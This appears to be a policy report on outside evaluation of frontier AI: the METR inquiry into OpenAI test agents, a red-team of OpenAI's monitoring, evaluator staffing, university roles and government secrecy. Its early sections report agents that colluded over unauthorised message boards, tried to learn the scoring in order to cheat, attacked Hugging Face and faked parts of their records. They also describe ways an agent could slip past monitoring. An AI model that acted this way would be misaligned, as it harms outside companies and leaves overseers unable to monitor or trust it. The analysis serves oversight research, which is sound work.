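This is useful because an evaluator can vouch for a conclusion without publishing all the evidence for it. But METR alone judges what is important. In the May report, it let the companies remove a number of interesting supporting details without noting the removals in the text or qualifying its statement. An unqualified statement therefore means that METR thinks its conclusions still hold despite any cuts, but it doesn't show how much the companies cut.

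### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR, tried to explain what the agents had done and why.

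The three were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but they returned in early August and again in mid-August, and revised their report heavily after each return visit. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they got a set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, they would have seen little more than a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used, all of them selected by OpenAI.

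They could at least check how complete the larger set was. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Yet the company had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or how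 good OpenAI's safeguards and response were.

About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So the investigators couldn't rerun the model with a slightly different task to see whether it would have behaved better or worse.

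The investigators had to work from records, far too many for three people to read. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they relied on it for most of the reading. Sol was an awkward choice because it had supplied the other 5 percent or so of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and played down plainly malicious acts. They noticed no outright lies but were not confident they would have detected one. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also faked parts of the record, apparently as small experiments.

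### Was the inquiry independent?

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, which paraphrases many of the others and marks where it does so. OpenAI also removed some facts about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented.

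Critics said no other industry would call this an independent inquiry. They argued that OpenAI could delete what it disliked and, if unhappy with the result, could refuse future access, withdraw the free computing or invite nobody next time. Some criticized the company but praised the investigators for doing what they could. Others were more troubled by the small team and narrow questions, or by the use of Sol, which would have been disastrous if the models really had been colluding against their overseers.

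The investigators concede in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted it. But they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they describe OpenAI as very forthcoming, citing the extra visits and the data it supplied when they asked.

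OpenAI says it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the affected software that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. It cited intellectual property as the reason for limiting quotations. Each explanation is plausible, but none addresses the complaint that the company under investigation set the limits.

The report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests that the company was not very aggressive in using its power to delete material. The limits on the investigation's scope probably weakened the report more than the redactions did. The investigators weren't allowed to look into the break-ins after 13 July or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so they had no findings on either, and a redaction statement covers only what happened to their findings. Their report is good evidence of how the agents behaved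 during one week, but weak evidence of how well OpenAI supervised them.

### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitors

During that inquiry, Rein was also at OpenAI, repeating the kind of test he had done at Anthropic, this time with Adam Kaufman of Redwood. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work, from 21 July to 11 August, with access to the company's code, its internal documents and the instructions given to the monitoring model. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two had an escort and used OpenAI computers that never left the building. This was a sensible precaution after METR's own security incidents in the spring.

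Rein and Kaufman tried to measure how much of the agents' activity the monitoring covered, which would be hard for an outsider to do without seeing the code. They estimated that 75 to 94 percent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, the figure was 99.2 percent. But a gap left about 10 percent of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July.

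When the test began, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This was a serious omission because agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

Rein and Kaufman also found several ways an agent could have avoided or disabled the monitoring. One would have hidden hundreds of actions. OpenAI redacted the details of that method, and in this case the redaction is well justified, because a future model might read them. Rein and Kaufman could not determine whether any agent had ever used any of the other methods.

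Wiblin had cautioned in May against treating Anthropic as uniquely vulnerable, since it was only the first company to invite such a test. The results at OpenAI support his point. At both companies, one or two skilled people found new weaknesses within three weeks, although both employ specialists to look for them.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's repairs are the easiest to credit to an outsider. The company took less than 24 hours to fix one of the problems Rein found, and it later patched some of the others. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). In October, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models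 at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. OpenAI's staff had spotted the gap in Codex monitoring before Rein and Kaufman arrived, and fixed it while the two were there. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the test began, reports that the company had already added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions after a long-running model misbehaved in internal use. Rein and Kaufman did not assess other changes that were under way during the test.

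The extension to training runs is harder to attribute. It came after the outsiders' test, but also after OpenAI's own agents attacked another company, which would have been reason enough by itself. We can safely say only that the outsiders documented the omission and made it harder to ignore.

Earlier work by outsiders inside AI companies may also have helped to change the terms of access for others. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that frontier companies committed in September to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo and three other groups in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which includes rules on disputes, staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication. METR is to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary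 agreement to test the monitoring again.

Apollo's terms meet some of the objections to the August inquiry. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A national project could copy this rule with little risk, because it lets readers know that information is missing without revealing it.

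Good publication terms are of limited use without access, though. Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did.

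### How many evaluators would a national project need?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A national project could instead bring in outsiders at four checkpoints for every major model, from training to wider use. The cases above give a rough idea of the staff this would take.

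An evaluator-week is one person working for one week. Rein's test at Anthropic took three evaluator-weeks, and the test at OpenAI took six. The August inquiry took 18 person-days on site, or 3.6 evaluator-weeks, not counting the writing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 104 evaluator-weeks.

| Work at each checkpoint | Basis for the figure | Evaluator-weeks |
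|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | Apollo's 104, divided among four checkpoints | 26 |
| Monitoring | Two people for three weeks, as at OpenAI | 6 |
| Dangerous capabilities | An assumed team of six for 20 working days, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for most tests | 24 |
| Total | | 56 |

If the project trained three major models a year, it would have 12 checkpoints and need 12 × 56 = 672 evaluator-weeks on site. Assuming each evaluator spends 22 weeks a year on site and the rest building tests, writing reports and taking holidays, the project would need about 31 people.

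Very few people have done this kind of work. Rein, Kaufman, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the August inquiry and the two monitoring tests between them. With Apollo's six, these 11 people could supply 242 evaluator-weeks, or 36 percent of the total. There are others, including the staff on Transluce's pilot, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says will last six weeks. The project would need the equivalent of nearly all of METR's 35 staff, but not all of them are evaluators, and METR has other work, such as evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

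The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

- With six major models a year instead of three, the project would need 1,344 evaluator-weeks, or about 61 people.
- If it ran the full set of tests at only one checkpoint per model and tested just the monitoring at the other three, it would need 222 evaluator-weeks, or about ten people.
- Each inquiry into a serious incident might add 12 evaluator-weeks, if three people spent four weeks on it, including the writing.

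These figures leave out full audits and tests of the project's defences against spies. They also assume everyone already has a clearance. AI could do more of the reading, as it did in August, but the evaluators would then need time to check its work. Preferably, they would also use a model from a different developer.

The existing groups could staff the lighter schedule, which needs about ten people, particularly if the project had absorbed the companies and the evaluators had no other developers to serve. They could not staff the full schedule unless the government started paying to train more people well in advance. A project short of evaluators should probably save the full set of tests for just before its own staff first use a model.

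## What could universities do, and how much of it could stay open?

Universities train the evaluators that a national project would be short of. They could also do basic research, lend specialist knowledge, and criticise the project from outside. Most of this work needs no secrecy and can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers would need the project's own models mainly to show that a method or finding still holds at the frontier.

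### Four contributions, with and without the project's models

Basic research on evaluation and alignment studies questions that apply to many models, such as why a lie detector trained on one kind of lie misses another. An open-weight model is often the best place to start. A university group can train a hidden flaw into a copy, check which methods find it, and publish everything so others can repeat the experiment.

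The group cannot learn from a small model whether its method works on a stronger one. A small model may be too weak to deceive anyone convincingly, so a detector that always catches it might still miss deception by the project's model. The project could run the group's code on its own model and report only whether the method worked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed giving academics more access than this, through government testbeds where they could study the internals of large models.

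Specialists in biology, cryptography or nuclear science usually need a model's answers more than access to the model itself. A virologist can write questions, test the scoring on an open-weight model, and judge whether an answer would save a novice months of work. But only answers from the project's model can show whether that model is dangerous. A cryptographer who receives a claimed attack on a cipher can check it without using AI. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because the US government treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even at a university, so the national laboratories are better suited to that work.

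Students can learn most of what they need on open-weight models. They would miss practice with the newest models and with a real monitoring system, but a few months on the job might make up for that. The larger problem is that an American doctorate usually takes five years or more, so a project that started suddenly would have to rely on people already in training.

Pay is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* notes that AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers. It also says that many top researchers have been looking for university posts, at much lower salaries, for more research freedom. A secret project could not match the companies' pay, and it could offer that freedom only if it left part of its research open.

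Outside critics mainly need information, such as what the project says its models can do and why it thinks they are safe. A critic can use an open-weight model to show that the type of safeguard the project uses fails there, but the project can reply that its own version is different, and the critic has no way to check. A tenured professor is harder to punish for an unwelcome finding than a contractor is, though most AI research depends on grants and computing that a government can withdraw.

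### How universities joined secret projects

Much of the Manhattan Project began on campuses, under government contracts. Columbia worked on separating uranium isotopes by pushing uranium gas through porous barriers, while the University of California's Radiation Laboratory used magnets. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, under the stands of a football field.

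The most dangerous and secret work soon moved off campus. The Chicago group rebuilt its reactor in a forest outside the city in 1943, and the bomb designers went to Los Alamos in New Mexico. The University of California employed the staff there and bought the equipment, while the army guarded the site. At first, even the university officials who handled the contract did not know what the laboratory was for.

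The University of California managed Los Alamos alone until 2006 and has since shared the job with other organisations. The contract gave the laboratory an employer that scientists trusted, but gave the rest of the university little influence over the work. In 1990 most professors who voted on the question wanted the university to give up its weapons laboratories, but its governing board renewed the contracts.

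A university-affiliated research centre (UARC) resembles an FFRDC, but it always belongs to a university and usually has more freedom to take other work. The largest is the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which has more than 8,000 staff on its own site about 20 miles from the main campus. Carnegie Mellon's FFRDC, the Software Engineering Institute, has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

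JASON, a group of academic advisers founded in 1960, let professors do secret work without leaving their universities. Its members, a few dozen scientists with security clearances, traditionally met in California for about six weeks each summer to study problems that government agencies gave them. In 1995 they concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, which helped persuade President Clinton to support a complete test ban.

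The JASON advisory group chose its own members, and in 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped it for refusing to admit people the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. When the Pentagon declined to renew the contract in 2019, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sponsored the group instead. JASON survived both times because more than one part of government wanted its advice.

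In most of these arrangements, secret work had its own site and permanent staff, whose careers did not depend on publishing. Students rarely needed secret work for their degrees, since a thesis that other scholars cannot read does little for a young researcher. During the Vietnam War, protesters argued that this separation was not enough. Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970. MIT gave up its Instrumentation Laboratory in 1973 but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which is on an air base.

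A professor would find it harder to keep the two kinds of AI work apart. Someone who spent the summer with the project's training team could hardly supervise students on efficient training in the autumn without drawing on what they had learned. Someone who spent it attacking the safeguards could return to campus more easily, provided the project said clearly which findings were secret.

A group like JASON therefore looks like a good way to bring professors into the evaluation of a secret model. Its members would already have clearances, and they would have six weeks, twice as long as METR's researchers spent testing the monitors at either Anthropic or OpenAI. But a group that meets only in summer couldn't follow a model through training, so the project would still need a standing team.

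### What NSDD-189 protects

A Cold War presidential directive gives some protection to the open part of university work. *National Security Decision Directive 189* (1985), or NSDD-189, covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. President Reagan issued it after a National Academy of Sciences study found that universities were only a minor source of the American technology reaching the Soviet Union.

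Under the directive, the results of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency has to classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. This rules out research that is officially open but that officials can still stop a professor from publishing. The Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in a 2010 memo by Ashton Carter, which the National Academies cite.

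The protection has several limits that would matter to a national project:

- An agency can classify the research, and the directive does not restrict which subjects it may choose. It also asks agencies to review existing grants periodically, so open work could become secret halfway through.
- The directive makes an exception for restrictions in federal statutes, which include the laws on exports and nuclear weapons. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it contained a loophole.
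- It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it wouldn't cover most of what a company or a national project does to build a model.
- It is a presidential policy, and a later president could revoke it.

A professor who studies how to detect lies by language models is doing fundamental research if she uses an open-weight model and a federal grant. The project might then give her an account on its own unclassified model, on condition that it can remove anything it wants from her paper. Her results would probably no longer count as fundamental research under the export rules, because she has accepted a sponsor's control over publication. If the model is classified, she needs a clearance and the directive gives her no protection.

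The terms of access could matter as much as the model. A project that wanted open university research could review papers only for a short list of secrets it had supplied, such as the model's design, and give up the right to object to conclusions. Lawyers would still have to check that export rules allowed even this.

### Foreign students and export rules

American export rules also apply inside the country. If a researcher in Boston shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the government can treat this as an export to that person's country. Fundamental research is exempt, so there are no restrictions on who may take part in it, according to a 2001 summary by COGR, an association of research universities.

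AI laboratories depend heavily on this exemption because students on temporary visas have earned roughly 60 percent of American doctorates in computer science in recent years. Without it, a professor might need a licence before some students could join a project. Classified work would exclude nearly all foreign students. The exemption covers only the results of research, so if the government controlled the export of a model's weights, a laboratory that received them would have to protect them even if its own findings were open.

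Current policy seeks to attract foreign researchers but also restricts them. In its national security science strategy of August 2026, the White House promises to attract and keep "top-tier global talent", according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). But ThePrint's *US' new science strategy tightens China-linked research ties at universities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 30 universities, including Harvard and MIT, to audit partnerships linked to China. Student visas used to last as long as the student's course, but the Department of Homeland Security has now limited them to four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. Universities and unions are challenging the limit in court, as AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) reports.

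Foreign governments target universities, so some of this caution is reasonable. But a spy gains little from a laboratory that works on open-weight models and publishes its results. Strict checks make more sense for the few groups that would handle the project's own models. Applying them to the whole field would reduce the supply of trained people the project needs.

### What governments pay for now

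AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run with CAISI, is the American programme closest to a national project's needs. It funds university research on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's research agenda, grew out of a January workshop with eight frontier AI companies and AI officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA will revise the agenda every six months.

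Several of the programme's research problems would be central to a secret project. One is how to stop an AI agent that works across classification levels from carrying secrets between them. Another is how to design tests that predict what an agent will do in real use, even if it can learn to recognise a test. A third is how to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without seeing inside the model. Academics could work on all three with open-weight models, but the programme also promises them computing and models on the scale that frontier companies use.

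In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each for up to one year. The first round was capped at $1.5 million per project, with computing budgeted separately, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. For a year, $1.5 million would pay three people at METR's highest advertised salary. It would pay for more people at a university, where much of it would support students.

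The rules keep the work fairly open. Projects must qualify as fundamental research and should release their results under permissive open-source licences. Foreign researchers can take part with approval, but only citizens and permanent residents can lead. FFRDCs and UARCs are excluded, which keeps the money on campus but also excludes the institutions that could most easily use the results in secret work. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects yet, so it is too early to say what the programme will achieve. It is also unclear whether the cloud access will let academics study models' internals or only prompt them.

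The government also funds training. The NSF's CyberAI scholarship program gives awards of up to $2.5 million to universities that train AI and cybersecurity specialists, and supports up to 25 projects a year. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes adding a fellowship for doctoral students and recent PhDs, including placements in government laboratories. The fellowship would cost about $40 million a year, a tiny fraction of a national project's budget.

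In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that gives academic and other researchers grants of up to £1 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI says it supports the fund because the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Pooling the money through AISI should give each company less influence over any one grant. But applications have closed, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar round is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

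### Ten thousand researchers or a secure room?

Under all these programmes, frontier models stay closed and academics get access to part of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks this is far too little. He argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that whoever first builds AGI will try to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether it was safe. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to believe, and would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks.

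Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that a small group of insiders believes is aligned. If the system is aligned, those insiders would have unprecedented power over everyone else. To prevent both outcomes, he wants developers to give at least ten thousand outside researchers, such as academics, monitored access to every model in internal use. Developers would also publish their best test results and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), which employees could criticise in public.

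He admits that this would help some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks it is worth doing because 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would go into studying the models. The weights would stay secret.

Critics reply that the access and the published results would reveal too much. Rivals who learn that a new method works know what to research and can raise money more easily. Those with access to the model could also train an imitation on its answers. This might help other American companies and the developers of open-weight models even more than China, since China can already learn more by spying. Critics also worry about misuse. Safety researchers often need a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and a monitor may be unable to tell a genuine test from an attempt to get dangerous instructions.

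Limits on use would reduce the second problem. If 10,000 researchers each had 1,000 conversations with the model a year, human reviewers checking a random 0.1 percent would read 10,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about a working year. But this check would miss any given dangerous conversation 99.9 percent of the time, so automatic filters would have to catch most of them.

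A scheme this large could not keep a secret from rivals. If each person has an independent chance *p* of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* people leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 3.5 percent for 36 evaluators and more than 99.99 percent for ten thousand researchers. A project that adopted Kokotajlo's plan should therefore show these researchers only information that it could tolerate a rival having.

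Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expects the opposite of Kokotajlo's plan. In *The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. They would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Without such security, he thinks China could steal the weights and algorithms, and the United States would lose the lead that could give it time for safety work. He calls plans for an academic computing cloud well meant but a "category error", because he expects superintelligence to be a matter of national defence. He thinks the government would manage the project better than start-ups would, but he is not confident that it would manage it well.

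### The facts on which they part

Both men think companies' security is too weak to stop China. Aschenbrenner believes the government could fix this. Kokotajlo doubts it, and points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The example supports his view that a rival would find out, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy is useless, because the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who stole a model's weights, though, would need only the computers to run it.

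They also differ on how rivals would react to news of a breakthrough. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing one would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, publishing test results does little harm. This is very hard to check from outside, and the answer could differ between a government with plenty of chips and one that is short of them.

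The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, goes further than Kokotajlo's essay. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends publishing almost all algorithms, code and experiments while protecting the weights. The table gives its rough guesses of how much would leak under three arrangements. The last column applies these guesses to the rate of progress in RAND's work on algorithmic secrets, at which two years of new methods cut the computing needed by a factor of eight, and assumes the rival discovers nothing on its own.

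| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Cut in a rival's computing needs after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% | 4.0 times |
| Research stays behind a security boundary, but staff come and go | 47% | 2.7 times |
| Staff live on site and cannot leave or communicate | 14% | 1.3 times |

The plan's writers say they are not security experts, so the numbers deserve little weight. But the order is plausible, and it suggests that most of the benefit of secrecy comes from confining the staff. Aschenbrenner's project would fall between the second and third rows, since its staff would have less freedom to leave but presumably some. A government that kept its project secret without confining the staff would be giving up outside scrutiny for a fairly modest gain in security.

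The AI Futures Project's plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, with inspectors from both countries in the data centres. The plan would be much riskier for a national project that was racing without such an agreement. The AI Futures Project concedes that full openness might discourage developers from running tests that could make them look bad. The plan's limit on outgoing data, about one megabyte a second, is only a partial defence, because a thief who controlled the whole connection could still copy a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in 12 days.

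It is also uncertain how much ten thousand researchers would find. METR and Redwood found new weaknesses at Anthropic and OpenAI with only one or two people, so more outsiders would probably find more. But those testers had internal information that Kokotajlo's researchers would not get. A large group with hosted access should be very good at finding jailbreaks and strange behaviour, but much less useful for checking monitors or proving that the project has no secret models. Kokotajlo's estimate of 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower is therefore too optimistic for some of the most important work.

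Part of the disagreement is about whom to fear, which better estimates of leakage would not settle. Aschenbrenner trusts that courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders would restrain a government with superintelligence, and he worries more about China and unaccountable chief executives. Kokotajlo thinks that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse such power.

A national project could still adopt much of what Kokotajlo proposes without publishing its algorithms. It could release its test results and most of its safety case, let a small group of professors with security clearances study the newest model, and give thousands of academics hosted access to the previous one. The hardest decision would be how long to wait before giving the larger group access to a model. A six-month delay would protect more of the project's lead than a shorter one, but by the time academics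 reported a fault, the project might already be using a much stronger model to write its code.

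## Who would the outsiders answer to, and could they stop anything?

In a national project, the government would build the model, pay its testers, decide which of their findings were secret, and judge whether a bad result was bad enough to stop work. A company can also shape what its invited evaluators publish, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face inquiry, but regulators, courts and Congress are outside the company and can act against it. An evaluator who challenged a national project would be opposing the government, and could commit a crime by giving classified evidence to a newspaper.

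### The halt to CAISI's reports

The government has already restricted its own testers while companies still own the models. About a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause was to last while the administration implemented the order, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

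The administration had a security reason. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker could use a detailed public evaluation to learn which model was worth stealing or jailbreaking, and a rival government could use it to learn how far American developers had got.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted much of this. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or poison its training data. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe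 Chinese models.

The halt did not cover everything. NIST's publications since June include assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and the draft guide to uplift studies. The public no longer sees the centre's evaluations of unreleased American models, which are the closest equivalent to a national project's own. But Scale AI published results for about 30 frontier models in October under its agreement with the centre, so an outside partner could still report some of what the government's testers could not.

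The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to work there under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP article, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), adds that the centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

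Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. They may be right, and the influence would matter, since a tester nobody consults is not much use. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. The temptation would be greater in a national project, because an unfavourable finding would embarrass the White House's own programme. Congress would not have to agree to any of these changes, because the centre's responsibilities are not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out.

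### Sixty pages withheld

The administration has also refused to release the framework under which it tests companies' models. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them early, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked for the framework.

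The government first produced 132 pages, which disclosed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

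Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the legal grounds. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials say that its release could cause "grave damage to national security". They also cite a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the protection for advice and deliberation within government.
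- 28 messages to AI companies name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. Officials say they drew these names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes.
- A draft executive order from May includes discussion of the government's legal authority. Officials withheld it to protect the president's communications and his lawyers' advice.

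There is a fairly good case for hiding the partners' names, because spies would want a list of the banks and power companies that hold an unusually capable hacking tool. The case for withholding the entire framework is weaker, because officials could probably release parts of it safely, such as how long a test lasts or how a company can dispute a result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, made a sensible distinction when he told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy had also argued that the document was still changing.

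Axios had reported in August that the framework was apparently unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of grave damage. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's grounds are valid.

In a lawsuit like this one, the government usually has to give the other side an index of what it is withholding and why. The public therefore knows that the framework exists, how long it is and what date officials gave it. It also knows that officials were naming trusted partners by 25 June, five weeks before that date. A national project could publish a similar index of its evaluations, so that outsiders could see that a test had taken place, and ask about it, without learning the result.

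### A board that could refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan for overruling a centralised project. She wants Congress to create a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid the project's riskiest steps. Its members would have the same access to data centres, information and people as contractors working on site. They would decide whether the project could train a model using more computing power than any before it, and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research.

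For each major model, the project would have to stop and ask permission at four checkpoints:

1. before the main training run starts
2. after that run, and before the further training that shapes the model's behaviour and skills
3. before the project's own staff use the model
4. before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case showing that the risk was acceptably low. An absence of bad test results would not be enough. For comparison, Hastings-Woodhouse cites the rule that a nuclear reactor's designer must show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set the equivalent limits for AI.

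A simple majority could settle reversible matters, such as a new testing method. Passing a checkpoint, or resuming training after an emergency pause, would take a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how large the supermajority should be, but its size matters a lot. Suppose a board has five members, each with an independent 30 percent chance of misjudging a model.

| Votes needed to proceed | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of refusing a safe one |
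|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 16% |
| Four of five | 3% | 47% |

The members would all read the same safety case, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and requiring an extra vote would protect less than these figures suggest. The figures still show the drawback of a supermajority. That drawback would be worth accepting if the team could return in a few weeks with better evidence, since a misaligned model already at work inside the project might be very hard to remove.

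Vacancies would cause trouble too. If approval required four-fifths of the members present, a president could get it by leaving seats empty. If it required four votes no matter how many seats were filled, two empty seats would stop the project. The second rule seems better, since it gives the president a reason to fill the seats.

Two other bodies would watch the project more closely than a board could. A special inspector general, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue, would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the rules could fail. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe before every checkpoint, but would have no part in deciding what to do about the risk. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that mixing these two tasks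 can distort estimates, though it didn't recommend separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separating them because she expects the pressure to beat other countries to be unusually strong.

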